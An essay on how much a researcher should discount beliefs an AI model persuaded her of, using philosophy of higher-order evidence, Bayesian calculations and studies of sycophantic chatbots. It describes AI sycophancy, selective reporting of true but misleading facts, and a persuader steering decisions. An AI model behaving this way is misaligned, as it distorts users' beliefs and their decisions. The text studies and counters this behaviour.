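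She proposes that to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should adjust your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. Ruth can use the assistant's record on other questions, tests of similar models, and the wording of her prompts, but she has to set aside the five arguments.

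Such an evaluation can also give someone a reason to trust a source. For example, Cohen could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students believed whatever he taught, while Oxford's was dull. He would then have had a reason to trust Oxford's students more, without assuming that they were right about the distinction. If Ruth knew that her assistant often told people they were wrong, she would have a similar reason to trust its agreement.

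Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require you to lower your confidence unless you had independent reason to think you were *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet this demand for all their beliefs at once, because they would have no beliefs left to reason from. But this objection is weaker when the demand applies only to a single assistant. Ruth has plenty of other beliefs to judge it by, so she can reasonably want some evidence that its lean is worth following.

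She still meets Vavova's weaker condition for doubt, because she needs no opinion about the technique to know that current models tend to favour the user's side.

### The reply that good reasoning is enough

If Ruth weighed the arguments correctly, one might say that she believes what her evidence supports, and that learning about the assistant should not make her give up that belief. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that his upbringing had inclined him towards it. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* lists Thomas Kelly and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio among the philosophers who have argued against giving up beliefs in response to higher-order evidence. Vavova notes that Kelly moved away from an earlier, stronger version of his view.

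The main objection to this reply is that it permits too much. On this view, someone who learned that a hypnotist had made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine could ignore the discovery, since it is not evidence about Maine.

The advice to keep a conclusion if you reasoned correctly is also hard to act on. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can ruin a pilot's judgment without her noticing. Suppose 100 pilots each calculate that they have enough fuel to reach a distant airport. They then learn that they have had hypoxia, and that pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at such calculations. About 50 of them are wrong, but the advice doesn't help them find out who, because all 100 think they calculated correctly.

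The reply has something in its favour, because before take-off the pilot would not have thought that the state of her brain affected whether a given gauge reading meant enough fuel. If she applies Bayes' rule in the usual way from that starting point, she should ignore the warning about hypoxia. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers whether she could avoid this result by treating her own reasoning as an instrument that might be faulty, like a thermometer, and finds that this doesn't work if she is truly unsure which conclusion her evidence supports. Most people would agree that the pilot should land early, but philosophers have no agreed mathematical account of why.

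Christensen thinks even someone who never made errors of reasoning should take seriously strong evidence that she had taken the drug. The evidence would be misleading in her case, but she would have no good grounds for ignoring it. He accepts the drawback that she could end up doubting something she had worked out perfectly.

The dispute matters less for Ruth than it seems to. Even if she judged each of the five arguments perfectly, Bayes' rule would still require her to account for how the assistant chose them. If Kelly and Lasonen-Aarnio are right, she could at most avoid the further discount for careless judgment.

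The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. The debunking argument doesn't commit it, because its conclusion is only that Ruth should be less confident. A critic would commit the fallacy by treating the fact that an AI persuaded her as proof that the technique will fail. So would someone who kept citing the assistant as a reason for doubt after she had tested the technique on next year's models and found that it worked. Her belief would then rest on the test, so how she first formed it would no longer matter.

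### When the evidence allows more than one view

Influences that change how a person reasons in general are less clearly a reason for doubt. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes two versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards for judging arguments, but students at each trust their own professors too much. A student who learns this has evidence that he has broken his own standards and should become less confident. He is like a pilot at high altitude who, in the words of a flying magazine that Elga quotes, "feels more confident and relaxed than at normal oxygen levels".

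In the other version, the universities teach different standards, and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks these students have no special reason for doubt. They may feel uneasy, but only because the story reminds them that we can't justify our most basic standards without using them. He argues that it must sometimes be reasonable to think that one got lucky. Otherwise, no reasonable person could ever accept that a coin toss had shaped her way of judging things, even after watching a video of the toss.

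An assistant could lead Ruth to break her own standards or to adopt new ones. If it led her to accept arguments that she would have criticized in a student's draft, she broke her own standards. But it might instead have taught her, over a year, to treat success on small models as a good guide to success on large ones. If she now applies this standard consistently, then on Elga's view she need not worry about where she got it.

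That seems too generous, for a reason Schechter gives in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*. If God gave you your standards of reasoning, he might have chosen the correct ones because he wanted you to know the truth, or he might have flipped coins. You couldn't prove that your standards were right in either case, but the second would be much more unsettling because you would have no explanation of why they should be any good. Schechter thinks that this lack is itself a reason to lower your confidence.

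Schechter's point applies especially well to AI because we know something about how models get their habits. If a developer had trained the assistant on forecasts that later proved true or false, that would explain why its standards for judging evidence might be good. If it learned those standards from raters who chose the answers they liked better, it would be partly a coincidence if the standards were good.

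Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, offers a different defence of beliefs with irrelevant causes. She argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable opinion, as when palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. If both opinions are reasonable, someone who learns that her upbringing led her to one of them can still reasonably hold it.

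Schoenfield argues that we should give up beliefs that are probably irrational, but that the chance of being wrong is not enough reason by itself. She imagines a thinker who sits alone in a cave and reasons perfectly about whether God exists. He knows that the evidence allows either answer, so if he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no grounds for thinking that he will pick the true one. If people had to give up any belief they formed in that position, he would have to give up his too, although nothing has influenced him.

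This defence does little to help Ruth. Two careful forecasters might reasonably put the technique's chances at 50% and 65% on the same evidence, but it is hard to believe that the evidence allows both 50% and near-certainty. Schoenfield is also more suspicious of beliefs that people form late, and Ruth formed hers a month ago. A religious upbringing shapes how someone thinks about everything else, so the beliefs it produces probably fit together. A view picked up in graduate school is more likely to conflict with standards the student already had.

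Schoenfield thinks you should refuse a pill that would give you different standards of reasoning, even reasonable ones, because you now think your own are more likely to lead to the truth. But she also thinks that if you discovered you had taken the pill years ago, you would have no need to worry. By this argument, a researcher has reason to avoid an assistant that would change how she weighs evidence, even if she would be content with the change afterwards.

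### A proof, a forecast and a value judgment

Suppose the assistant gives Ruth a one-page proof that her technique must work on a simplified kind of model, and she checks every line. The conversation caused her belief, but the second premise is false because, if the theorem is true, no model could have given her a valid proof of the opposite. It also doesn't matter that the assistant chose what to show her, because no omitted fact could make a valid proof invalid.

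The remaining risk is that she missed a mistake. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's proofs contain an error, that she catches 90% of errors, and that she never rejects a sound proof. The chance that a proof she has accepted is wrong is then

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.5%.

If 30% of the assistant's proofs contained errors, the chance would be about 4%. The quality of the source still makes a small difference, which she can reduce by checking again when she is fresh. She should be more careful about what the theorem means. It concerns a simplified model, and the assistant may have suggested that simplification because it made the technique look good.

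Her forecast that the technique will work on next year's models is different, because it rests on several relevant but inconclusive considerations and on her sense of how much weight to give them. An assistant with the opposite lean could have given her five respectable arguments against the technique, and she could have checked those too and found no flaws. All three premises are plausible here, so she should be less confident than she was at the end of the month. But she can keep her beliefs about any test results she has checked herself, and reconsider only how much those results show about larger models.

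A value judgment is harder to assess. Suppose the conversations also convinced Ruth that researchers should always publish the flaws they find in safety techniques, even when criminals could exploit them. The third premise is that the model's lean does not track the truth, but people disagree about whether value judgments can be true. Even if they can, nobody can score a model's past value judgments against later events, as they could its forecasts. Ruth would therefore find it hard to show whether the lean is reliable.

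The model's larger store of information is also less of a reason to follow it here. In Schoenfield's example, an atheist accepts that the local priest knows far more about the Bible but doesn't defer to him on whether Jesus performed miracles, because the priest weighs evidence differently. Similarly, an assistant may be able to state every published argument about disclosure, yet its answers may give more weight to openness, or to caution, than Ruth thinks right.

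If there are no truths about values, a suspicious source is not enough on its own to make someone reconsider a preference, according to an account of Elga's views in Rationally Speaking (2013), a philosophy blog. They need some further reason, such as a conflict with another preference that they care about more. For example, a man who likes wearing flashy clothes but hates being embarrassed in front of his friends should go with whichever matters more to him. Suspicious sources make us wary because preferences that come from them often have such problems.

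So Ruth can ask whether her new view about publishing fits with her other values, such as not helping criminals. Her view may also depend on factual claims, for instance that criminals usually discover these flaws on their own. If the assistant persuaded her of that claim, the debunking argument applies to it as it would to any other factual claim.

### When the advice to discount also came from a model

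Ruth's assistant may have advised her to trust her conclusion about the technique less. If she should discount what it persuades her of, perhaps she should discount that advice too, which seems to return her to her original confidence in the conclusion.

She isn't, because doubting the advice only weakens it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that her credence should be 50% if the advice is right and 95% if it is wrong, and that she is 80% sure that it is right. One way to combine these is to take the average, weighted by how likely each is:

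0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a more careful version of this principle, on which your credence should match your best estimate of the rational credence. Now she remembers where the advice came from, and becomes only 60% sure of it. Her credence should rise to 68%, still far below 95%. She could also doubt the 60% figure, but small changes to it would move her answer by only a few points.

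Ruth can also check the advice without the assistant. Cohen, Elga, Christensen and Vavova published their arguments years before modern chatbots existed. If she reads the originals and finds them convincing, her reason for discounting no longer depends on the assistant, even if it first told her about them.

The regress is a serious problem only when the influence extends to everything a person could use to correct for it. Elga assumes, to keep his example simple, that hypoxia doesn't affect how the pilot reasons about the news that she may have hypoxia. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen imagines a case without such an assumption, in which he learns that he has taken a drug that gives people wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid inaccurate beliefs caused by drugs. He answers "It beats me" when asked how one should rationally react.

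Vavova describes a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't evaluate that belief independently, because he would have to set aside everything else he believes. Vavova's rule therefore doesn't require him to change his mind, though he could still be wrong. Ruth is not in that position, since she learned statistics and most of her field before she had an assistant. A student who has learned a whole subject from one model is closer to it. She could get out of it by learning part of the subject from textbooks, experiments or other people, which would give her something to compare with what the model taught her.

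## How large the discount should be

Ruth is nearly certain that her technique will hold up, but she has good reason to be less certain. If she goes back to 50%, she may spend a year building a second safeguard she doesn't need. If she only drops to 95%, she probably won't build one. To choose a number, she has to estimate how likely she would have been to hear five strong arguments for the technique even if it were going to fail.

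### Arguments chosen for their conclusion

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. He can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty boxes do. This is true and relevant, and so is his next remark. But with enough signs to choose from, he could apparently make you believe anything.

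The solution is to update on the fact that he made the remark, as well as on its content. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think both biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says your credence that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how they chose which flips to report. Here is your credence under three possible reporting rules.

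| How she decided what to report | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| She picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| She names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| She names every head | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head doubles the odds, so three heads bring them to 8 to 1. Under the second, you were likely to hear about three heads whichever way the coin was biased. The chance of at least three heads in ten flips is 99.7% if the coin favours heads and 70% if it favours tails, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Under the third, you can infer from her silence that the other seven flips were tails.

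The same reasoning applies to a test result that Ruth has checked. Suppose the assistant told her about the success on a larger model that took her from 50% to 75%, and she confirmed it in the published paper. If this is the only test anyone has run, the assistant had nothing to choose from, and 75% is right. But suppose ten groups each ran such a test, and the assistant would have mentioned any success it found. Even if the technique will fail, each test had a 30% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success was 97%, compared with almost 100% if the technique will hold up. Ruth should then move only from 50% to about 51%. The paper is the same in both cases, so she can't learn how much to discount by checking it.

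What the assistant leaves out can also be evidence. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) reviews economists' models of why people listen to someone who is trying to persuade them. When listeners can verify claims, speakers may reveal even mediocre news, because silence would look worse. If Ruth asks for tests on large models and the assistant offers only tests on small ones, she should become less confident. The inference is weaker than it would be with a salesman, because the assistant may have searched badly.

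In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky adds that your credence should rise while the clever arguer keeps finding new points and drop sharply when he stops, because you then know he has no more. A chatbot's stopping point is less informative. The chatbot may give five arguments because the user asked for five, or because five arguments fill an answer of the usual length.

### Five arguments from one assistant

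Ruth can now calculate a discount. Call an assistant slanted if it argues for one side of her question largely regardless of the evidence, whether because it has a lean of its own or because it is following hers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that her assistant is slanted, and that it produces a strong argument for the technique with these probabilities:

| Assistant | If the technique will work | If it will fail |
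|---|---|---|
| Not slanted | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 0.8 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A strong argument here means one Ruth can find no flaw in. If a month of agreement has made her read less carefully, she should raise the numbers in the last column.

She starts at 50% and hears one strong argument. The chance of hearing it was

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86 if the technique will work, and

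0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it will fail.

The likelihood ratio is 0.86 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.54, which raises her probability to 61%. If she had known the assistant was not slanted, the ratio would have been 4 and her probability would have risen to 80%.

If she asks for a strong argument and gets none, the ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.32, and her confidence should fall to 24%. This is a bigger change than the move to 61%, because even a slanted assistant can usually find a strong argument.

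Ruth heard five arguments. If she ignores the possibility of slant, she multiplies her odds by 4 for each one. The result is 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, a credence of 99.9%, which is roughly her credence at the end of the month.

If instead chance determines separately for each answer whether the assistant is slanted, each argument multiplies her odds by about 1.54, and five arguments bring them to about 8.5 to 1, or 90%.

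But an assistant that was slanted on Monday is probably still slanted on Friday. If the slant is the same throughout, she has to work out the chance of all five arguments together:

0.4 × 0.8⁵ + 0.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.485 if the technique will work, and

0.4 × 0.2⁵ + 0.6 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.197 if it will fail.

The ratio is about 2.5, which takes her to 71%.

The last answer is lower because hearing only arguments for one side is also evidence that the assistant is slanted. After five such arguments, the chance of slant has risen from 60% to 81%. Each argument therefore adds less than the one before. Ruth's credence goes from 50% to 61%, then 65%, 67%, 69% and 71%. Another five would take her only to 80%.

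Ruth used one assistant, which kept notes on her views, and she probably asked her question in a similar way each time. So the right answer in this example is much closer to 71% than to 90%. Opening a new chat would not change that, because the assistant's training stays the same.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, apply the same principle to any source whose reliability is uncertain. In their set-up, if a source has been right three times and wrong once, its first report doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second report that agrees with the first multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, because both reports depend on the same unknown reliability.

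A report that repeats an earlier one should not make Ruth more confident. If two of her five arguments rest on the same small experiment, she has fewer than five independent arguments. Her assistant may also count repeated evidence as new. Huang and colleagues trained two small language models to judge evidence and then showed them the same evidence passed along eight times. After ordinary training, the repetition shifted the models' answers by about as much as a move from 50% to 74%. If Ruth pastes a summary of last week's chat into this week's, her assistant might treat its own earlier argument as further support.

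The 71% answer depends on the made-up numbers, some more than others. The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the slant fixed.

| Change to the example | Credence after five strong arguments |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Chance of slant is 5% | 95% |
| Chance of slant is 30% | 80% |
| Chance of slant is 90% | 66% |
| Slanted assistant can argue well for a failing technique half the time | 96% |
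| Slanted assistant can argue for a failing technique as well as for a working one | 58% |
| Assistant had ten chances to give a strong argument and managed five | 30% |

Ruth's answer changes by only 14 points as the chance of slant goes from 30% to 90%. It depends much more on how easily a slanted assistant could have defended a technique that is going to fail. If that would have been hard, the five arguments are good evidence even from a source she distrusts. Someone who knows the field can partly judge how hard that would have been by trying to write the opposite case.

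The last row shows how selective memory can mislead Ruth. She remembers five good arguments, but if she asked ten times and has forgotten the five weak replies, the conversations were evidence against the technique.

### Persuading someone who allows for slant

If Ruth discounts correctly, she can't expect the assistant's answer to raise her credence on average before she asks it anything. In the example with one argument, she has a 71% chance of hearing a strong one and going to 61%, and a 29% chance of hearing none and falling to 24%. The average is 50%, where she started. As Little explains, if she expected to be more confident after the conversation, she should already be more confident now. So if Ruth notices that talking to her assistant nearly always makes her surer of the technique, and she could have predicted this, she isn't discounting enough.

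Even a person who discounts perfectly can be led to act as someone else wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. She knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report his results honestly, but he can choose which investigation to run. He designs one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

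Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's investigation implicates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she correctly thinks each implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60. Her average credence in guilt across the 100 defendants is still 30%, because she is certain that the other 40 are innocent. The prosecutor hasn't fooled her about anything, but without his investigation she would have acquitted everyone.

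Ruth could have a similar problem if she planned to drop her second safeguard at 70% confidence. Someone who knew this could design an assistant to bring her just above that level as often as possible. The discount would keep her credences accurate on average, but it wouldn't stop the designer from influencing her decision.

Little doubts that this model explains most real political persuasion, because it assumes that the persuader commits to a strategy in advance and sticks to it whatever he finds. The assumption may fit chatbots a little better, since a developer settles much of a chatbot's behaviour before anyone talks to it. But the developer would also have to know how confident each user must be before acting, and want to exploit that. Ruth is more likely to have a problem with an assistant that tries to please her than with one designed around her decisions.

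### A simulated user and a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a long conversation in which the user's opinion and the chatbot's choice of facts influence each other. The user is trying to work out whether a claim is true and starts by giving it a 50% chance. Each round has four steps.

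1. The user states an opinion. If her credence in the claim is 70%, she says it is true 70% of the time and false the other 30%.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100%, it is sycophantic and picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
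4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the wrong answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

In the first version, the sycophantic chatbot could invent facts, and the user assumed that it was impartial. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but even 10% sycophancy raised the rate measurably. When every reply was sycophantic, half of all conversations spiraled. The replies then carried no information about the world, so the user became certain of whichever side she happened to start on. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer, so following the user's opinion did harm beyond that of saying false things.

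In the second version, the chatbot could report only true facts. Spirals were less common, but they still increased with sycophancy, and 10% sycophancy was again enough to raise their rate.

A short calculation shows how true facts can do this. If a user states the wrong answer, a fully sycophantic chatbot of this kind can support it whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. If she states the right answer, she hears a misleading fact only when both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% confidence, she is equally likely to state either answer, so 40% of the facts she hears are misleading, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But once a run of misleading facts has made her more than about 70% confident of the wrong answer, she states it so often that most of the facts she hears are misleading, and the conversation tends to push her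 further from the truth.

The simulated chatbot has only two facts to choose from. If it had ten, it could find a true but misleading one 99% of the time. An assistant discussing Ruth's question can choose from a whole research literature, so having to tell the truth may restrict it less than it restricted the chatbot.

In the third version, the user fully understood the chatbot's strategy but didn't know how sycophantic it was, so she estimated this from its replies while also updating on the claim. Spirals became much rarer. When the chatbot could invent facts, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Once that share reached 60%, the rate of spirals fell, because the user soon noticed that the chatbot agreed with everything. When it could report only true facts, the rate kept rising with sycophancy. The truthful chatbot was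 therefore more dangerous for this user, probably because selective reporting of true facts is harder to notice than invention.

Knowing about sycophancy does help, because Bayesian updating limits how often a user who knows about it can go wrong. If she starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues worry about the remaining risk because a billion people use chatbots, so even a small fraction of them is a lot of people. For one researcher deciding how much to discount, it matters more that most of the danger came from not discounting at all.

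These results depend on several assumptions. The user tells the chatbot what she thinks in every round, which gives it a view to agree with. She learns about the claim from nobody else for 100 rounds, so no outside evidence can interrupt a spiral. In the first two versions she doesn't suspect sycophancy, whereas real users seem to allow for some of it. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its facts, which no real user does. Chandra and colleagues report that changing the starting credence or the 99% threshold changes how many spirals occur, but not the pattern. Ruth's month closely fits the first two assumptions, since she had a hunch to share and no other new evidence.

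Some evidence suggests that such loops also happen in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the same chat logs from delusional users that Moore and colleagues studied. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user, though a better fit does not prove causation.

### Where an estimate of slant could come from

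The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that we really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply to the evidence they pass on. People have a lifetime of experience with those filters but only a few years with chatbots, and the usual ways of judging a source don't transfer well to them.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through five of these. People trust a source that has authority, that writes like an expert, or that says plausible things. They test it on matters they already know about, or they compare it with other sources. He argues that each of these methods works badly on a chatbot:

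- A chatbot has no authority, because it produces text without any concern for whether the text is true.
- Among humans, writing like a physicist goes with knowing some physics. A chatbot learns the style separately, so the style is no longer a sign of knowledge.
- An absurd claim can still expose a bad answer, but a plausible claim earns little trust, because a chatbot's tone doesn't reliably distinguish a guess from an assertion.
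- When a human expert is right about everything you can check, it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. A chatbot can be right about a famous topic and wrong about an obscure one next to it.
- Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and if you are going to consult traditional sources as well, it isn't clear why you need the chatbot.

His examples come from 2023. In one, ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science well, then wrongly said that the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis. Current assistants can search for a source and link to it, which weakens his argument about authority. His points about style and testing a source on familiar topics still apply.

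Even if these methods worked, they would only help Ruth decide whether to believe a claim. She would learn almost nothing from them about how the assistant chose it.

Magnus also argues that a single reliability figure for chatbots would be meaningless, because accuracy varies with the model, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. Slant varies with the same factors, so Ruth needs an estimate for her kind of question, worded as she would word it.

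The best published figures come from *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026). The study used 349 factual claims and 32 messages about each, some implying that the user believed the claim and others that the user doubted it. Other AI models estimated how much confidence in the claim each message and each reply expressed. The score is the change in the model's expressed confidence as a percentage of the change in the user's, both measured in log odds. At 0, the model's answer doesn't depend on what the user seems to think, and at 100 it shifts as much as the user's view does.

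When users asked a question, leading models in August 2026 scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher, from 17 to 70. Suppose a model would express 50% confidence to a neutral user, and Ruth writes as if she were 90% confident. A model that scored 28 would express about 65% confidence to her, and one that scored 70 would express about 82%. "Will this technique hold up?" is therefore a safer message than "Draft a plan that relies on this technique", even if Ruth's view is equally obvious in both.

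These scores have a large margin of error. Two AI models wrote the test messages, and in conversation every assistant scored 8 to 22 points higher on one model's messages than on the other's. The scores also don't measure any lean that stays the same whatever the user thinks, so an assistant that favoured the technique regardless of Ruth's view would score 0.

A low score doesn't guarantee a balanced list of arguments either. Conlon and Schwardmann found the usual tilt towards the user's side in Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the model that scored about 0. They asked about decisions rather than factual claims, which may explain the difference. But a model could also give everyone the same verdict while listing more points for what each user already thinks. Ruth changed her mind because of the arguments, so the list matters more than the verdict in her case.

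The other numbers in her calculation can be roughly checked. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 50% to 70% of frontier models' replies are sycophantic, which they treat as an order-of-magnitude figure. Her 60% falls in that range, though the share of replies that are sycophantic differs from the chance that one assistant is slanted throughout. In the conspiracy experiments, a model that had to be accurate still argued for the theory in about 85% of conversations, and most of the theories were false. That is close to the 0.8 in the example, but arguing for a claim is easier than arguing for it so well that a specialist finds no flaw. On a technical question, 0.8 may be too high, in which case the right credence would be above 71%.

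### The cost of ignoring arguments

With so many uncertain numbers, Ruth might prefer a simpler policy of giving no weight to anything an AI argues. The best-known defence of such a policy is *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), in which the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history.

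Alexander decided to ignore arguments about archaeology and believe the professors. If someone shows him a brilliant case for a new chronology, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He points out that this follows from Bayes' rule if false arguments sound exactly as convincing to him as true ones, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

The policy is right under that condition, but Ruth doesn't seem to meet it. A model restricted to accurate claims moved non-specialists more than twice as far towards the truth about conspiracy theories as away from it. Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

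When he ignores Velikovsky, he can also rely on a view that many experts have spent their careers testing. Ruth's question has no settled answer, so if she ignores the month's arguments, she goes back to the 50% she had before. That number was only her guess from the evidence she had then, and she shouldn't favor it just because it came first.

Refusing to listen to arguments also protects false beliefs. Alexander notes that most people defend themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He thinks people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everyone believes is false. AI safety is a young field, so it probably has several widely held beliefs that are false.

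Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an argument because someone selected it, since you could use this excuse against any argument you dislike. His warning applies to a more tempting version of the policy, which is to ignore AI arguments only when they are unwelcome. If an argument annoys you, you probably know the subject and have already heard the best points for your own side, so you have little reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding further evidence in your favour. If Ruth had started the month as a well-read sceptic about her technique, the five arguments would have covered the side she knew less well, and she would have needed a smaller discount for what the assistant left out.

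People can also over-correct without ignoring the AI completely. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses the term "automation neglect" for updating less on an AI's recommendation than Bayes' rule requires. A standard way to model this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of one half, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 only doubles them, so someone who should go from 50% to 80% only reaches 67%.

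Ruth can compare over-correction and credulity by how far each moves her from the right credence. Suppose someone scores her forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, a common method that rewards honest credences. Using the wrong credence then adds the square of its distance from the right one to her expected penalty. Ignoring the five arguments leaves her at 50%, and accepting them at face value takes her to 99.9%. The right credence in the main example is 71%, so ignoring them is the smaller mistake, at 21 points off instead of 29. But if the chance of slant were below about 46%, the right credence would be closer to 99.9%, and ignoring the arguments would be the larger mistake.

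Ruth may still feel that it is safer to doubt a safety technique too much than too little. That is a good reason to build the second safeguard at a credence of 71%, or even at 95%, if a failure would be terrible, but she should still report the credence she has. The official who reads her report will probably add a safety margin too, and if Ruth has already lowered her number to be safe, he will count the same caution twice.

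## Checks a researcher can run alone

Ruth's 71% depends on guesses about her assistant, and she can replace some of them with measurements in an afternoon. The table lists seven practices, with rough guesses at how much effort each would take. Nobody has yet run the most useful experiment, which would compare the accuracy of researchers who follow such practices for a month with that of researchers who don't.

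| Practice | Error it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a credence and reasons first | Forgetting where you started | Tested with AI on single decisions, with mixed results | 5 minutes |
| Ask without revealing your view | Agreement with the user | Tested on AI models, but not on users' beliefs | Almost nothing |
| Compare two sessions with opposite stated views | Agreement with the user | Tested on AI models as a way to measure agreement | 30 minutes |
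| Seek the strongest opposing case | One-sided evidence | Borrowed from research without AI, plus one test on models | 1 hour |
| Rebuild the argument from primary sources | Selected or false claims | Borrowed from ordinary research practice | A day or more |
| Return after a delay | Temporary persuasion | Borrowed; no test as a remedy | Weeks |
| Ask a person who has not used the model | Relying on one source | Borrowed from research on human advice | An hour of someone else's time |

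### Writing down a credence first

Before opening the assistant, Ruth writes down her question, how confident she is in her answer, her main reasons and what would change her mind. The question should be precise enough that someone could later judge whether her answer was right.

A written note also preserves doubts that a conversation might remove. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If Ruth has written "50%, no idea about larger models", she can later ask what she has learned about larger models.

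Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for making people commit to a judgment before they see a system's advice. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduces over-reliance on AI in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. No one seems to have tested whether forcing protects people from manipulation in longer conversations.

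A written credence does let Ruth measure how far she moved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a standard measure called the weight of advice. If she wrote 40%, the assistant said 80% and she ended at 70%, the weight is

(70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75,

so she moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's view. This may have been too far or not far enough, depending on how good the advice was.

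Recording an answer before seeing an AI's advice may not stop the advice from changing it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% where it agreed. Many analysts in the coin-flip trial also switched after taking a side. Writing down 50% doesn't affect which arguments Ruth hears or how good they sound, so she can be persuaded just as easily, although she will have a better record of how her view changed.

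*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants, warns that mandatory checks can also use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. If Ruth's 50% was a careless guess, she should say so in the note, so that she doesn't later treat it as an opinion worth defending.

### Why the comparison needs a control question

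Ruth's opinions would have changed somewhat over a month even without an assistant. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, and the participants didn't know it would.

The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings fluctuated much more. From the size of those fluctuations, the researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

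They also showed how drift can mislead. Between rounds, they adjusted an AI system to pick ideas more like those the scientists had rated highly. The scientists rated the new ideas higher, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

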